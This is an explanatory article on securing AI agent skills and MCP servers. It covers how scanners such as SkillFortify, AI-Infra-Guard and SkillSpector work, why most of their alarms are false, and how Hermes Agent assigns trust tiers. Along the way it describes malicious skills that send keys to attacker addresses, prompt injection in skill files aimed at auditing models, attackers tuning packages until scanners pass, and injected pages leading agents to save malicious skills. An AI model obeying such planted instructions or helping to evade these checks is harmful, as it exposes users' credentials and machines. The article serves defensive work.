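Data-flow analysis could show that the weather script's key reaches `api.weather.example` and that no secret goes to the keyboard shop. But the thief's copy has the same flow to a different address, so the analysis still needs a list of trusted addresses or a person who recognises the server. It also needs a separate parser for each programming language, and it is of little use when a skill's plain-English instructions tell the agent to move the data.

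In *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, Bhardwaj (2026) tested a scanner called SkillFortify on 540 skills, half of them malicious. The scanner's data-flow analysis caught no skill that its pattern matching had missed. Bhardwaj says in the introduction that combining the two finds attacks that patterns alone would miss, but reports in the abstract that data-flow analysis added nothing on this collection. The result might be different with attacks chosen to test data flow.

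### Comparing what a package needs with what it declares

SkillFortify's main check works out which capabilities a skill uses and compares them with the ones it declares. For each kind of resource, the analysis assigns one of four levels of access: none, read, write or admin. A skill fails if its code could exceed a declared level. Unlike the pattern scanners, SkillFortify offers a guarantee. Bhardwaj proves that a skill that passes cannot exceed its declared access when it runs, provided the model covers its behaviour.

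The guarantee covers only whether a skill stays within its declared capabilities, and a skill can still do harm within them. If the weather skill and the thief's copy both declared that they read an environment variable and use the network, both would pass. Someone therefore has to judge whether that declaration makes sense for a weather skill. The reported scores also imply that SkillFortify, despite the guarantee, missed 20 of the 270 malicious skills.

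Packages often have no declaration to compare with. OpenClaw's marketplace did not require one from publishers when Bhardwaj wrote. MCP servers describe the inputs of their tools, but the protocol has no field in which a server could state that it will only search files and never run a command. A user can still apply the idea by hand, by writing down what the package should need before looking at the code. For the weather skill, that is one key and one address. Anything else the scan finds needs an explanation.

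### A language model as the reader

A language model can attempt this comparison automatically. It can read SKILL.md, infer what the skill is for, and check whether the scripts do anything else. *Securing the AI Agent*, by Yang and colleagues, describes Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, which uses pattern matches only as clues. The program indexes the folder and searches for suspicious text, such as commands that pass a download to the shell. The model then uses a small set of restricted tools to open files, decode obscured text and compare what the skill does with its stated purpose. It classes the skill as normal, suspicious or malicious without running it.

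A skill that reads a `.env` file, where developers often keep secrets, may be legitimate if it manages configuration but is suspicious if it is an unrelated utility. An outgoing web request is just as ambiguous. A model given the weather skill could reasonably conclude that a forecast service needs its own key, but it might not recognise the attacker's address as wrong if the name looked convincing. AI-Infra-Guard therefore also queries Tencent's threat-intelligence service about download addresses and file hashes.

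ClawHub publishes reviews of this kind. In one from April 2026, shown in *ClawScan security* (2026), the model gpt-5-mini rated a skill for routing work between agents as benign, with high confidence. It explained that the code, instructions and requested environment access fitted the skill's purpose, and that the skill asked for no unrelated credentials. The review also advised users to confirm where the skill came from, which a pattern scanner would be unlikely to do. The reason given was that the skill's SKILL.md contained only a placeholder for the GitHub address.

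Yang and colleagues call over-reporting the dominant failure of a model used as an auditor, and they devote much of each detection instruction to cases that the model should not report. A package's files may also contain prompt injection aimed at the model, such as an instruction to suppress a finding. AI-Infra-Guard's model is instructed to treat all file contents as data and cannot read outside the skill's folder. The folder restriction limits what the model can do to the machine if it follows an injected instruction, but the model could still return a false verdict.

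AI-Infra-Guard can scan an MCP server's source code or test the server while it is running. To scan the code, the model identifies what the project does, looks for problems, and then reviews its own findings to remove false positives. For a running server, the model has only the tool descriptions and the replies to test calls, which can be enough to catch tool poisoning. Testing a local server requires starting it first, so this test should run in a container with no real secrets.

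The source-code mode also directs the model to focus on flaws that an attacker can trigger over the network and to discard or downgrade the rest. This makes sense for finding weaknesses in an honest server, but it works less well for a malicious local server, because the attacker wrote the code and doesn't need a way in.

A model is also slower than a list of patterns, and each scan costs money if the model belongs to an outside provider. *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) surveys scanners for MCP servers and describes one that reduces the time and expense by using the fastest and cheapest method first. This scanner is called MCP-Guard, but it is a different system from the one in the paper's title. It starts with patterns, then uses a neural network trained on examples of MCP attacks, and finally uses a language model to help decide uncertain cases.

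NVIDIA's SkillSpector also has two stages. According to *AI Agent Skill Security Scanners*, the first always runs and combines 64 patterns with code analysis, malware signatures and a lookup in OSV. The second is optional and uses a language model to reassess borderline findings. Cisco's scanner can query its model several times and take a majority vote, which should reduce the effect of occasional odd answers but multiplies the cost of the model calls.

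The same comparison recommends using the model only for findings above a chosen severity. This saves money on harmless skills, but a skill whose harmful instructions match no pattern never reaches the model, even though the model is the best method for reading such instructions. Most of the harmful elements in confirmed malicious skills were in SKILL.md files, so it makes more sense to have the model read every SKILL.md and save money on the scripts.

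### Choosing the files

The scan should cover the exact files that will run, which for a skill means the whole folder at the version to be installed, including scripts and configuration files. If the scanner skips some file types, a person should inspect or remove those files. Skills Guard lets a skill include a `.skillignore` file that lists paths to leave out of the scan. Authors use it for drafts and release notes, and it cannot exclude SKILL.md. A reviewer should read the list and every file it excludes.

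A scan of the folder does not cover software that the skill will fetch later. For example, *Hermes Agent Health Check*, a skill listed on ClawHub, audits Hermes projects by running the Python package `hermescheck`. The listing's review finds the skill coherent and places the main risk in that package, which the user has to install separately. It suggests inspecting the package or pinning its version before installing it, and using a virtual environment or container.

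For an MCP server from npm, the command `npm pack` followed by the package's name and version downloads the archive without running its install scripts. On PyPI, `pip download` with the option `--only-binary=:all:` accepts only prebuilt packages, which avoids running build code. The user can then scan the unpacked files. A malware lookup can cover all of a server's dependencies, which few people will read in full.

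### Choosing what blocks an installation

A sensible starting point is to block a package with critical findings until a person has explained them, have someone read high-severity findings before installation, and log the rest. Cisco's scanner can return an error code when a finding is above a chosen severity, which lets an automated build stop.

Medium findings for installations without a version number deserve more attention than their severity suggests, because the scan covered none of the code that the command will fetch. Raising these findings to high is reasonable if the scanner's rules are adjustable.

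There should also be a way to approve a false alarm. Hermes has no way to override a "dangerous" verdict on an ordinary third-party skill, so someone who wants the weather skill may be tempted to copy its folder in by hand, which skips the scan, the lock file and the log. A written exception that records the finding, the reason and the content hash is safer, because it stops applying when the files change.

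### Choosing what runs offline

Some methods send information to other companies, which matters if the package is private or its instructions describe internal systems.

| Method | Can it run offline? | What it may send out |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern scanning | Yes | Nothing |
| Syntax-tree and data-flow analysis | Yes | Nothing |
| Malware lookup | Only with a local copy of the data | Package names and versions |
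| Reputation services | No | File hashes or web addresses |
| Language model | Only with a model on the user's own hardware | The text of the files it reads |

SkillSpector supports local models and has an offline fallback for its OSV lookup. The comparison lists only cloud model providers for Cisco's scanner, though the scanner's static analysis works without them.

Hermes can also run a second scan with NVIDIA's tools. According to Nous Research, it needs no API key and looks for leaked personal data, hidden characters, faulty scripts and licence problems. SkillSpector provides the security check. The results are advisory and never block an installation. If the user has not installed NVIDIA's program, Hermes skips the scan without a message.

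The OSV lookup also gives no warning when the network fails, so a missing warning can mean either that the check found nothing or that it never ran. On a machine with valuable credentials, an installation should wait until every required check has produced a result.

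## How much a scan result tells you

A scanner can miss a malicious package or flag a harmless one. Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of malicious packages the scanner flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless packages it flags.

Precision is the probability that a flagged package is malicious. It depends on the scanner's sensitivity and false-positive rate, and on how common malicious packages are in the place the package came from, so it can't be calculated from the two rates alone.

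### Why most alarms are false

A registry of 100,000 skills would contain 160 malicious ones at the 0.16% rate that researchers confirmed on two large aggregators. This example assumes a scanner with 90% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate, both made-up figures.

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 144 | 9,984 | 10,128 |
| Passed | 16 | 89,856 | 89,872 |
| Total | 160 | 99,840 | 100,000 |

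Only 144 of the 10,128 alarms, or 1.4%, are true. The scanner correctly passes nine in ten harmless skills, but there are 624 harmless skills for every malicious one, so false alarms far outnumber true ones. A pass lowers the chance that a skill is malicious from 0.16% to about 0.018%.

For any prevalence p, sensitivity s and false-positive rate f, the formulas are:

```
chance that a flagged package is malicious = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))
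chance that a passed package is malicious  = (1 − s)·p / ((1 − s)·p + (1 − f)·(1 − p))
```

During the campaigns of early 2026, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues confirmed by hand that 1.9% of the skills on ClawHub were malicious. At that rate, the same scanner flags 1,710 malicious skills and 9,810 harmless ones, so about 15% of the skills it flags are malicious. A skill that passes still has a 0.21% chance of being malicious, which is higher than the chance for an unscanned skill from the other registry, so a skill's source can matter more than its scan result.

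Raising a scanner's sensitivity barely reduces the share of its alarms that are false. In the registry with 160 malicious skills, only 1.6% of alarms would be correct even if the scanner caught all 160. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 10% to 0.14%, or one harmless skill in 700.

A quick way to compare scanners is by the ratio s/f, the factor by which an alarm multiplies the odds that a package is malicious. The ratio is nine in this example. If a scanner flags malicious and harmless packages equally often, the ratio is one and an alarm leaves the odds unchanged.

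### What tests of scanners have found

Measured error rates are often worse than the assumed ones, and they vary widely. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) tested open-source scanners on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills that had not been used to choose the settings. When any alert counted as an alarm, Cisco's Skill Scanner flagged 73 of the malicious skills and 33 of the harmless ones. Switching on its optional language-model step, with a small local model, made both results worse: it flagged 68 malicious skills and 40 harmless ones.

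Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MaliciousSkillBench*, got almost the opposite result with the same scanner, which flagged 2.5% of the malicious skills and 1.1% of the harmless ones. They counted only findings rated high or critical, and they gave the scanner each skill's main instruction text without the accompanying scripts. The test skills were also different, so it is unclear how much each change contributed. A claim that a scanner "catches 91% of malicious skills" therefore means little without the threshold, the files scanned and the kind of skill tested. In the same benchmark, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, with its language model off and its own blocking threshold, caught none of the 839 malicious skills.

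SkillFortify did worse than chance. It flagged 25% of the malicious skills and 50% of the harmless ones, so a flag was evidence that a skill was harmless. In Bhardwaj's own test, it had flagged none of 270 harmless skills. Bhardwaj had generated those skills to contain nothing malicious, and warns that real ones would be a harder test because they routinely start other programs and use the network.

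Wang and colleagues also trained simple text classifiers. The best one wrongly flagged 9% of harmless skills when the test skills came from the same collections as the training skills. It wrongly flagged 62% when they came from other collections, apparently because it had learned to treat unfamiliar writing as malicious.

*SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 2,000 harmless skills and 266 malicious ones covering 16 types of attack. Most of the malicious skills are real skills with an attack inserted. The paper's static scanner gives each skill a risk score, and a randomly chosen malicious skill outscored a randomly chosen harmless one 93% of the time, but at the chosen threshold the scanner missed 38% of the attacks. In a single run, 37% of its alarms were false, compared with 11% in cross-validation, which repeats the test on different parts of the data.

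The researchers then scored the SKILL.md files of 138,133 real skills and flagged 2,414. They read the highest-scoring ones and found mostly legitimate security tools, such as skills for penetration testing. These tools need the commands and file paths that the scanner treats as suspicious.

Some newer tools reportedly raise far fewer false alarms. SkillGate uses patterns only to select passages for a language model to judge. Yang and colleagues tested it on 1,650 skills, 9% of them malicious, and measured a sensitivity of 77% and a false-positive rate of 1.13%, or about 17 false alarms. Two existing scanners produced 261 and 756 false alarms on the same skills. *SkillSentry* (2026) reports a sensitivity of 96% and a false-positive rate of 4.15% for a tool that runs each skill. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, with the strongest models, caught nearly every malicious skill in a benchmark of 5,520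 cases, according to Yang and colleagues (not the group that tested SkillGate). The developers of all three tools did their own testing, and Tencent's developers also compiled the benchmark. SkillFortify's results are a reason to wait for outside tests of these tools.

In *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, Alfred and Bob (2026) describe an audit by Workloft, a small firm that runs a fleet of agents. Workloft used SkillSpector, without its language model, to scan 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files in actual use. The scan produced 276 high or critical findings. Workloft read every one, and none was malicious. Seven flagged real issues, such as two old skills that told the agent to read a credentials file directly. The other 269 were false alarms, set off by documentation, test files, uninstall instructions and skills that quoted an injection phrase to warn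 the agent against it.

Workloft then planted ten malicious skills of its own, and a rule that blocked anything with a high or critical finding stopped nine of them. The same rule would have blocked 41 of the 107 harmless items.

The last column below applies each pair of measured rates to a registry where 0.16% of skills are malicious.

| Scanner | Tested by | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Share of alarms that would be true |
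|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, any alert | Truong-Le and colleagues | 91% | 55% | 0.3% |
| Cisco, high or critical, instruction text only | Wang and colleagues | 2.5% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| SkillFortify, instruction text only | Wang and colleagues | 25% | 50% | 0.08% |
| SkillSpector without a model | Alfred and Bob | 90% | 38% | 0.4% |
| SkillsMetric, single run | Chen and colleagues | 62% | About 5% | 2% |
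| SkillSentry | *SkillSentry* | 96% | 4.2% | 4% |
| SkillGate | Yang and colleagues | 77% | 1.1% | 10% |

Even with the best rates in the table, nine alarms in ten would be false. Precision depends on the share of skills that are malicious, so a published figure rarely holds in real use. Truong-Le and colleagues report a precision of 93% for their own system, but 57% of their test skills were malicious. With the same error rates in the registry above, its precision would be 1.6%.

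There is less evidence about MCP servers. Hao and Tan (2026), in *MCP Pitfall Lab*, checked tool descriptions and input schemas for four kinds of design fault, such as a recipient field that accepts any address. The check scored 0.73 on a measure that combines precision and sensitivity, where 1 is perfect. They needed a record of the tools running to find faults in how data passes from one tool to another. All these faults were developers' mistakes, so the score is weak evidence of how well such a check would find a malicious server.

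### What further evidence adds

When an alarm has a 1.4% chance of being true, it makes sense to look for more evidence, such as the result of a second scanner. If two scanners each multiplied the odds of malice by nine and made their mistakes independently, alarms from both would raise the chance of malice from 0.16% to about 11%.

Different scanners seldom flag the same skill. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared the results of VirusTotal, a static analyser and SkillSpector on 67,453 ClawHub skills. At least one of them flagged 53% of the skills, but all three flagged only 0.69%, and 82% of the flagged skills were flagged by just one. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on skills.sh, where five scanners agreed on flagging only 33 of 27,111 skills.

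The scanners' results differ partly because they look for different things. ClawHub's automated review rated 206 of the skills malicious. VirusTotal, which looks for known malware in the bundled files, flagged 73% of those 206. SkillSpector, which looks for risky instructions and excessive authority, flagged 7%. No one checked these verdicts by hand for the dataset, and the researchers work for OpenClaw and for NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector. Still, a clean result from one scanner is weak evidence that a skill is free of attacks the scanner was not built to find. Adding scanners covers more kinds of attack but produces more false alarms.

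Running the package in a container gives better evidence than static analysis alone. In the study that ran 4,287 skills flagged by static analysis, 3.7% were malicious, compared with 21% of the 762 that also did something suspicious when run. Behavioural testing therefore made an alarm more than five times as likely to be right, but people still had to read the logs and code to identify the malicious skills.

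Liu and colleagues claim a larger gain, with 99.6% precision and a 150-fold improvement over static analysis alone. But they measured that precision on 300 skills, half of them malicious. Even if the 99.6% is accepted, it is 27 times the 3.7% for static analysis alone, not 150 times.

Truong-Le and colleagues isolated the effect by keeping the language model the same and changing what it received:

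| Evidence given to the model | Harmless skills flagged (of 60) | Malicious skills missed (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's content | 21 | 26 |
| Content and pattern matches | 3 | 52 |
| Content and a record of a test run | 5 | 17 |
| All three | 5 | 12 |

The record of the test run helped far more than the pattern matches. A second model produced it by working through each skill in a container for up to five minutes, with instructions to skip anything dangerous and note what the skill had instructed it to do. The researchers ran the judging models on eight data-centre graphics processors, so few people could repeat the check at home for every installation. They also warn that one run without suspicious behaviour does not prove a skill harmless.

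SkillSentry's developers attribute its low false-positive rate to two checks on the effects a skill has when run: whether they disappear when the skill is disabled, and whether the advertised task needs them. On the same benchmark, scanners that used language models or agents without these checks flagged 43% to 54% of the harmless skills.

Flagged skills can also look less suspicious when read alongside the project that contains them. In a March 2026 study, Holzbauer and colleagues took 2,887 cases that both Cisco's scanner and a language model had flagged, and had a model compare each skill with its GitHub repository, reading parts of the README and up to three other files. Only 15 cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious. The check cost about one US cent per skill.

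This is consistent with the calculation that almost all such alarms are false, but it does not show that the other 2,872 cases were safe. Two reviewers looked at 18 of the repositories and judged them all benign, but a sample that small can only rule out a malicious share above about 15%. The researchers left out ClawHub, where the worst campaigns took place, because its skills have no repository to compare. An attacker can also write a convincing README or hijack an honest project that already has a genuine one.

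### Limits that no scanner escapes

No scanner can classify every program correctly. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, and a similar argument applies to scanners. Suppose a scanner always finished and always gave the correct verdict. A programmer could then write a program that runs the scanner on its own code, does harm if the verdict is "safe", and does nothing if the verdict is "harmful". Either verdict would be wrong, so no such scanner can exist.

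The proof still allows a scanner to be right about nearly all the packages that people actually publish. A scanner could also avoid every miss by flagging whatever it cannot prove safe. SkillFortify's analysis aims for a guarantee of this kind, which Bhardwaj notes does not limit false alarms.

The bigger problem in practice is that the files often don't show whether a skill is safe. The weather skill and the thief's copy differed only in who owned a web address. *The sorry state of skill distribution*, a June 2026 article from the security company Trail of Bits, reports that Anthropic's official skills for Office documents include a script that loads a replacement library into LibreOffice. In a stranger's skill, this would look like an attack, but the script is probably there because LibreOffice wouldn't run in Anthropic's restricted environment without it. Safety can even depend on the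 user, since an instruction like "Upload the error log to the support server" is fine at the company that owns the server but can be harmful elsewhere.

Malicious instructions in plain language are harder to detect than malicious commands. A command has to follow a fixed grammar to run, but an instruction to an agent can be worded in endless ways, in any language the model can process, so no list of patterns can cover them all. A language model handles paraphrase better because it responds to meaning, but it still has to assess whether a politely worded request is legitimate, often with no information about the user's organisation.

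Anyone can run a public scanner, so an attacker can keep changing a package until it passes and then publish it. In June 2026 Trail of Bits reported getting malicious skills past every scanner it tested, including those used by ClawHub and skills.sh.

This makes a pass, in particular, less reliable. Suppose that attackers tested half of the 160 malicious skills in the example against the scanner first. The scanner then misses 88 skills instead of 16 (those 80 and 8 of the others), and a skill that passes has a 0.10% chance of being malicious instead of 0.018%. Published sensitivities mostly don't account for such testing. The SkillGate tests, for instance, explicitly assume an attacker who doesn't know the scanner is in use.

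### What scanners do well

Trail of Bits concludes that skill scanners don't work and recommends small, curated collections instead, one of which it publishes for free. Its conclusion is fair for careful attackers, but much of the malware on record is careless or copied. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 607 (86%) used a fake setup step, as the "Yahoo Finance" skill did. A scanner that recognises this trick can catch hundreds of skills. Files that attackers reuse unchanged are even easier to catch, because their hashes stay the same.

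Such scans cost very little. SkillSpector took about 3.5 seconds per skill at Workloft, and the SkillsMetric scanner processed 142 skills a second.

Scanners also help a registry choose which skills people should read. Reviewers picking skills at random would have to read 90,000 of the 100,000 to expect to find 144 of the 160 malicious ones. With the assumed scanner, they would expect to find the same number by reading the 10,128 skills it flags. With SkillGate's measured rates, they would find about 123 by reading roughly 1,250 skills, which a registry could manage.

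False alarms are mainly a burden for registries. If a scanner has a 10% false-positive rate, a person who installs ten packages a year can expect one unnecessary review a year. That is little work to protect a machine that stores credentials for a cloud account.

### Acting on a pass, a caution and a block

A pass means that the scanner found nothing it looks for in the files it read. The package might still be malicious, so the user should continue with the remaining steps and not treat the pass as a reason to give it more access. The scanner's version and settings are worth recording with the result. If a package failed last week and passes today, someone should check what changed.

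A warning often reflects how much a package can access rather than what its author intends. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) measures the two separately, since an honest skill can have enough access to do serious damage if something goes wrong. ClawHub's review rates 38% of skills "suspicious", and Koc and colleagues explain that the label means the user should review the skill before trusting it. They mention a remote control for Roku televisions, written by a known OpenClaw maintainer, that got this label. The skill was genuine, but its description did not properly disclose that it could also take commands through Telegram.

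Someone reviewing a caution result should first look at what the package accesses, then check whether it discloses that access and could work with less. If a package reads five keys but needs only one, the reviewer may be able to install it with just that key. If the package's purpose doesn't explain the access at all, the reviewer should treat the caution like a block.

A block should stop the installation until a person has reviewed the package. Workloft treats its own blocks this way because the scanner flags so many harmless items. However, a package that matches known malware, by hash or by an entry in a malware database, should be refused outright, and other machines should be checked for it.

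For other blocks, the written exception described earlier needs a reason for every finding. With the assumed scanner, about 69 in 70 blocked packages are harmless, and someone who has dismissed dozens of false alarms will be tempted to dismiss the next one unread. Having to write down the reasons makes that harder. The reviewer should not run the package on a normal machine to test it, or rely on the package's own comments to explain a finding. If nobody can explain a finding, the package should not be installed, even though it is probably harmless, because a one-in-70 chance of exposing every password on the machine is too high for a convenience that another package can usually provide.

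### Testing a scanner with planted samples

Published error rates may not apply to a given scanner and its settings, but anyone can run a small test like Workloft's. The samples should look malicious to a scanner but be harmless if an agent reads one by mistake. For example, a planted SKILL.md might tell the agent to send the contents of a key file to a web address. The tester fills a fake key file with nonsense and uses an address ending in `.invalid`, a suffix reserved so that it never resolves to a real site. No sample should contain working malware or a command that deletes files.

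A reasonable procedure has these steps:

1. Write about ten samples that cover different kinds of attack, some in code and some in plain English, before reading the scanner's rules. Otherwise the test measures how well the tester copied the rules.
2. Keep the samples in a temporary folder that no agent loads skills from, and never run them.
3. Scan them with the exact command and threshold that will guard real installations. SkillSpector's default verdict would have passed four of Workloft's ten samples, whereas blocking on any high or critical finding stopped nine.
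4. Scan the harmless packages already in use with the same settings, to measure the false-positive rate. A scanner that blocks everything would catch all ten samples.
5. For every miss, find out whether the scanner skipped the file, matched nothing, or reported a finding below the threshold. Workloft's one miss was a JavaScript file that SkillSpector had rated medium, because part of its analysis did not cover that language.
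6. Disconnect the network and scan again, to find out whether a failed online lookup stops the installation.

The scanner is third-party software too. Workloft pinned it to one version, read its build files before installing it, and ran it with no API keys and no network access.

If a scanner catches nine of ten malicious samples, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%, and that range applies only to attacks like the ones the tester thought of. The test is more useful for finding a scanner that is misconfigured or skips a whole type of file, so it is worth repeating after every update to the scanner or its rules.

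## Setting trust tiers and an install policy

A scanner gives the same result for the same files wherever they came from, but the source affects how likely a flag is to be right. In the earlier example, a flagged skill on a large aggregator had a 1.4% chance of being malicious. In a well-run company's own repository, perhaps one skill in 100,000 is malicious (a made-up figure), so a skill flagged by the same scanner has about a one in 11,000 chance of being malicious. It is still safer than an aggregator skill that passed the scan, for which the chance is about one in 5,600.

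Knowing the source can also answer questions that reading the files doesn't. If the company that runs the weather service published the weather skill, the key goes to the company that is meant to have it.

A trust tier records this kind of knowledge in advance, and an install policy assigns allow, ask or block to each combination of tier and verdict.

### The policy in Hermes Agent

*Skills Guard* contains the install policy that Hermes applies to skills:

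| Tier | Which skills | Safe | Caution | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builtin | Skills that ship with Hermes, and optional ones kept in its repository | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Trusted | Skills in `openai/skills`, `anthropics/skills`, `huggingface/skills` and `NVIDIA/skills` | Allow | Allow | Block |
| Community | All other skills from outside | Allow | Block | Block |
| Agent-created | Skills that the agent writes for itself | Allow | Allow | Ask |

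A skill counts as trusted only if its repository exactly matches one of the four. Skills from a repository called `openai/skills-extra` would get the community tier, as would anything from a GitHub account named `official`.

"Ask" in the last row is misleading, because Hermes doesn't ask the user. According to a comment in the code, the agent receives an error and can try again without the flagged content. The row applies only if the user has turned on scanning of agent-written skills.

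Nous Research's documentation limits the override flag, `--force`, to caution verdicts, and the code does the same for trusted and community skills. However, a comment at the top of the source file suggests that the flag lifts any block on a community skill.

Suppose a deployment skill in OpenAI's repository tells the agent to run a command with `sudo`, which grants administrator rights. Skills Guard rates this as a high-severity finding, so the verdict is caution. The skill is in the trusted tier, so Hermes still allows the installation.

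A later version of the same skill also mentions AGENTS.md, which is a critical finding. This changes the verdict to "dangerous", and Hermes won't install the skill even with `--force`. The finding is probably a false alarm, since there are good reasons to mention that file in a skill for coding agents. The user can wait for the maintainers to change the skill or the rule, or use the written exception described earlier.

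Suppose a stranger publishes the first version on ClawHub. The finding and the caution verdict are the same, but the skill is in the community tier, so Hermes blocks it. A user who has read the files can still install the skill by running the command again with `--force`.

The trusted and community rows differ only in the caution column, and `--force` removes that difference. Under this policy, the trusted list therefore only saves the user from typing `--force` after a caution verdict.

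The table does not cover MCP servers. Nous Research's *Security* describes a separate setting for them, `trust: untrusted`, which makes Hermes ask before it calls any of a server's tools that can change something. The prompt appears only when the agent calls a tool, so it does not block code that the server runs at start-up.

### What each kind of evidence proves

Most of the evidence people offer that a package can be trusted is about who published it. This evidence helps only if there is already a reason to trust the publisher.

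A fixed list, like the one in Hermes, shows that the maintainers trust certain organisations, but they may not have read every skill in those organisations' repositories. A place in the default catalogue means even less, since Hermes offers about 480 scientific skills from two outside collections without any setup but installs them at the community tier.

The official MCP Registry, still in preview, requires publishers to prove only that they own a GitHub account or a web domain, according to Model Context Protocol documentation dated July 2026. Errico and colleagues found essentially the same rule in 2025. The registry also checks the package itself. An npm package's `package.json` file, for example, must give the same server name as the listing, which stops publishers from listing other people's packages as their own.

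OSV's *CVE-2026-45781* (2026) describes a flaw in the equivalent check for container images. The registry skipped the check whenever the service hosting the image returned a "too many requests" error, so a publisher could claim someone else's image. The entry rates the flaw as low severity, and version 1.7.9 of the registry software fixed it.

Proof of ownership can also go out of date. The security company OX examined 15,465 public MCP servers and found some on expired domains, according to The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026). Anyone can register an expired domain and then control the address that agents connect to. OX also found no vetting by the marketplaces that list these servers.

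*The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* (Model Context Protocol) advises users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The registry's maintainers rely partly on the public to report bad servers (Model Context Protocol, 2025). They remove malware and spam but leave up servers with security vulnerabilities. A removed server's entry normally stays available with the status "deleted", and each marketplace that copied the entry decides whether to drop it.

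A cryptographic signature is better evidence of origin. The publisher computes it from the package's files with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that the files have not changed since they were signed and, provided nobody else has the private key, that the publisher signed them. It does not show that the package is harmless, since the developer of the malicious Postmark server could have signed the version that stole mail.

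NVIDIA's repository includes a signature and a descriptive card with each skill, and an automated process drops skills that lack either. A comment next to NVIDIA's entry on Skills Guard's trusted list mentions this, but the code that assigns the tier checks only the repository's name, not the signature.

A build attestation, also called provenance, is a signed record of the source code and automated build that produced a package. On npm, the build must run on GitHub Actions or GitLab CI/CD, and a public log records the signing certificate. According to npm's *Generating provenance statements*, provenance gives users a verifiable link to the source and build instructions but does not guarantee that a package has no malicious code. Someone still has to read the source and build instructions to check for it.

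Attackers showed this limit on 11 May 2026, when they published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* calls the attack the first documented case of malicious npm packages with valid provenance. SLSA (2026), the project behind a standard for provenance attestations, explains that the attacker got code into a cache that TanStack's real release process later used. That code took the publishing token and released the packages with attestations that named the correct repository and workflow.

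An attestation is still useful against an attacker who has stolen only a maintainer's npm token. The attacker can publish a release from another machine, but that release will either have no attestation or have one that names the wrong build. If every earlier version of a package had an attestation and the newest doesn't, that is a good reason to stop the installation.

Human review is the only evidence here about what a package does. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Security Policy* describes Skills Guard as a review aid and says that the real boundary for third-party skills is the user's review before installation. That means reading the scripts as well as SKILL.md. If a user installs a malicious skill without reading it, Nous Research does not count that as a vulnerability in Hermes. A review covers only the files the reviewer read, and its quality depends on the reviewer's skill and patience.

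A high download count is weak evidence that a package is safe, even when nobody has inflated it. Errico and colleagues give the example of `mcp-remote`, a legitimate package with more than 437,000 downloads and a flaw that let a malicious server run code on the user's machine. One of the infected TanStack packages had more than 12.7 million downloads a week.

A long record of good work is harder to fake than a download count, but attackers have faked one. MolTrust cites the 2024 backdoor in xz-utils, a widely used set of compression tools. The attacker contributed legitimate work for about three years and became a co-maintainer before adding the backdoor. Any reputation system would have rated that account highly until the backdoor was discovered.

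### How tiers fail

An attacker who hijacks a trusted publisher also gets the publisher's tier. The infected release of Postman's MCP server, for instance, came from the genuine package. Hermes would still block a skill from a hijacked repository on its trusted list if the scan had critical findings, but it would let high-severity findings through. A malicious instruction that matches none of the scanner's patterns would pass in every tier, and people are less likely to read a skill from a famous company.

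Hermes never scans its builtin skills, and the policy would allow them whatever a scan found. Scanning them would probably add little protection, because anyone who could alter those skills could probably alter Hermes itself, including the scanner. But each update adds any newly bundled skills, so the agent can acquire instructions that the user never chose. The command `hermes skills opt-out` stops updates from adding them.

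Skills that the agent writes are a bigger concern, because a web page with a prompt injection could lead the agent to save a malicious instruction as a skill and follow it in later sessions. The setting `skills.write_approval` holds every change the agent makes to its skills until the user approves it, and the user can see exactly what would change. It is off by default and separate from the setting that scans these skills.

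#### Trusting a project directory

Many code repositories now contain skills for the people who work on them. Hermes does not load these until the user runs `hermes skills trust` in the project. After that, it loads them in every session started there, including unattended scheduled jobs. A project skill also replaces any of the user's own skills with the same name.

The user decides only once whether to trust a project, but its contents keep changing. Hermes rescans a changed skill but blocks it only if the verdict is dangerous, so trusting a project in effect moves all its present and future skills from the community row to the trusted row. If a project the user trusted last year now includes a stranger's skill, Hermes can load that skill without asking, even if it would block the same skill on ClawHub.

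A project directory can contain risks other than skills. Harness, a company that sells software-delivery tools, describes ChainDrop, an npm worm reported in August 2026 that also planted configuration files for Visual Studio Code and Claude Code. Opening an affected repository in either program could run the malicious code even if the user installed no packages. Some of the worm's packages also had valid provenance. A prompt to trust a project therefore deserves as much care as an installation, and the user should ask who can add files to the repository, since they may include strangers.

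#### Overriding by habit

A block does not protect users who override it without reading the findings, and Hermes's documentation may encourage this. One of its example commands installs Anthropic's PDF skill with `--force`. Anthropic's repository is on the trusted list, so a caution verdict would not block the skill anyway. The flag cannot override a dangerous verdict either, so here it only skips the confirmation question.

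Hermes guards against habitual approval better when it asks about risky commands. The user can approve a command once, for the session or always, and "always" means Hermes won't ask about that kind of command in any future session. `hermes approvals suggest` looks through past approvals and proposes commands to allow permanently, such as `git push` after 14 approvals. It never proposes recursive deletion, `sudo` or changes to credentials, however often the user has approved them, and nothing takes effect until the user accepts it. Similarly, when installing packages, a team can stop asking about a harmless rule that fires every week, but it should never let overriding critical findings become routine.

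People also learn to ignore warnings when they are repeatedly warned about the same finding. Alfred and Bob describe a simple remedy at Workloft, where the nightly scan alerts staff only to findings that nobody has reviewed.

### Does a short list scale?

MolTrust mainly criticizes Hermes for having only four entries on its trusted list. A publisher with a year of clean, useful skills has the same standing as a new account, and can move up only if the maintainers add its repository by hand. MolTrust proposes a new tier for publishers who have proved their identity through any compatible service, and discloses that it sells one.

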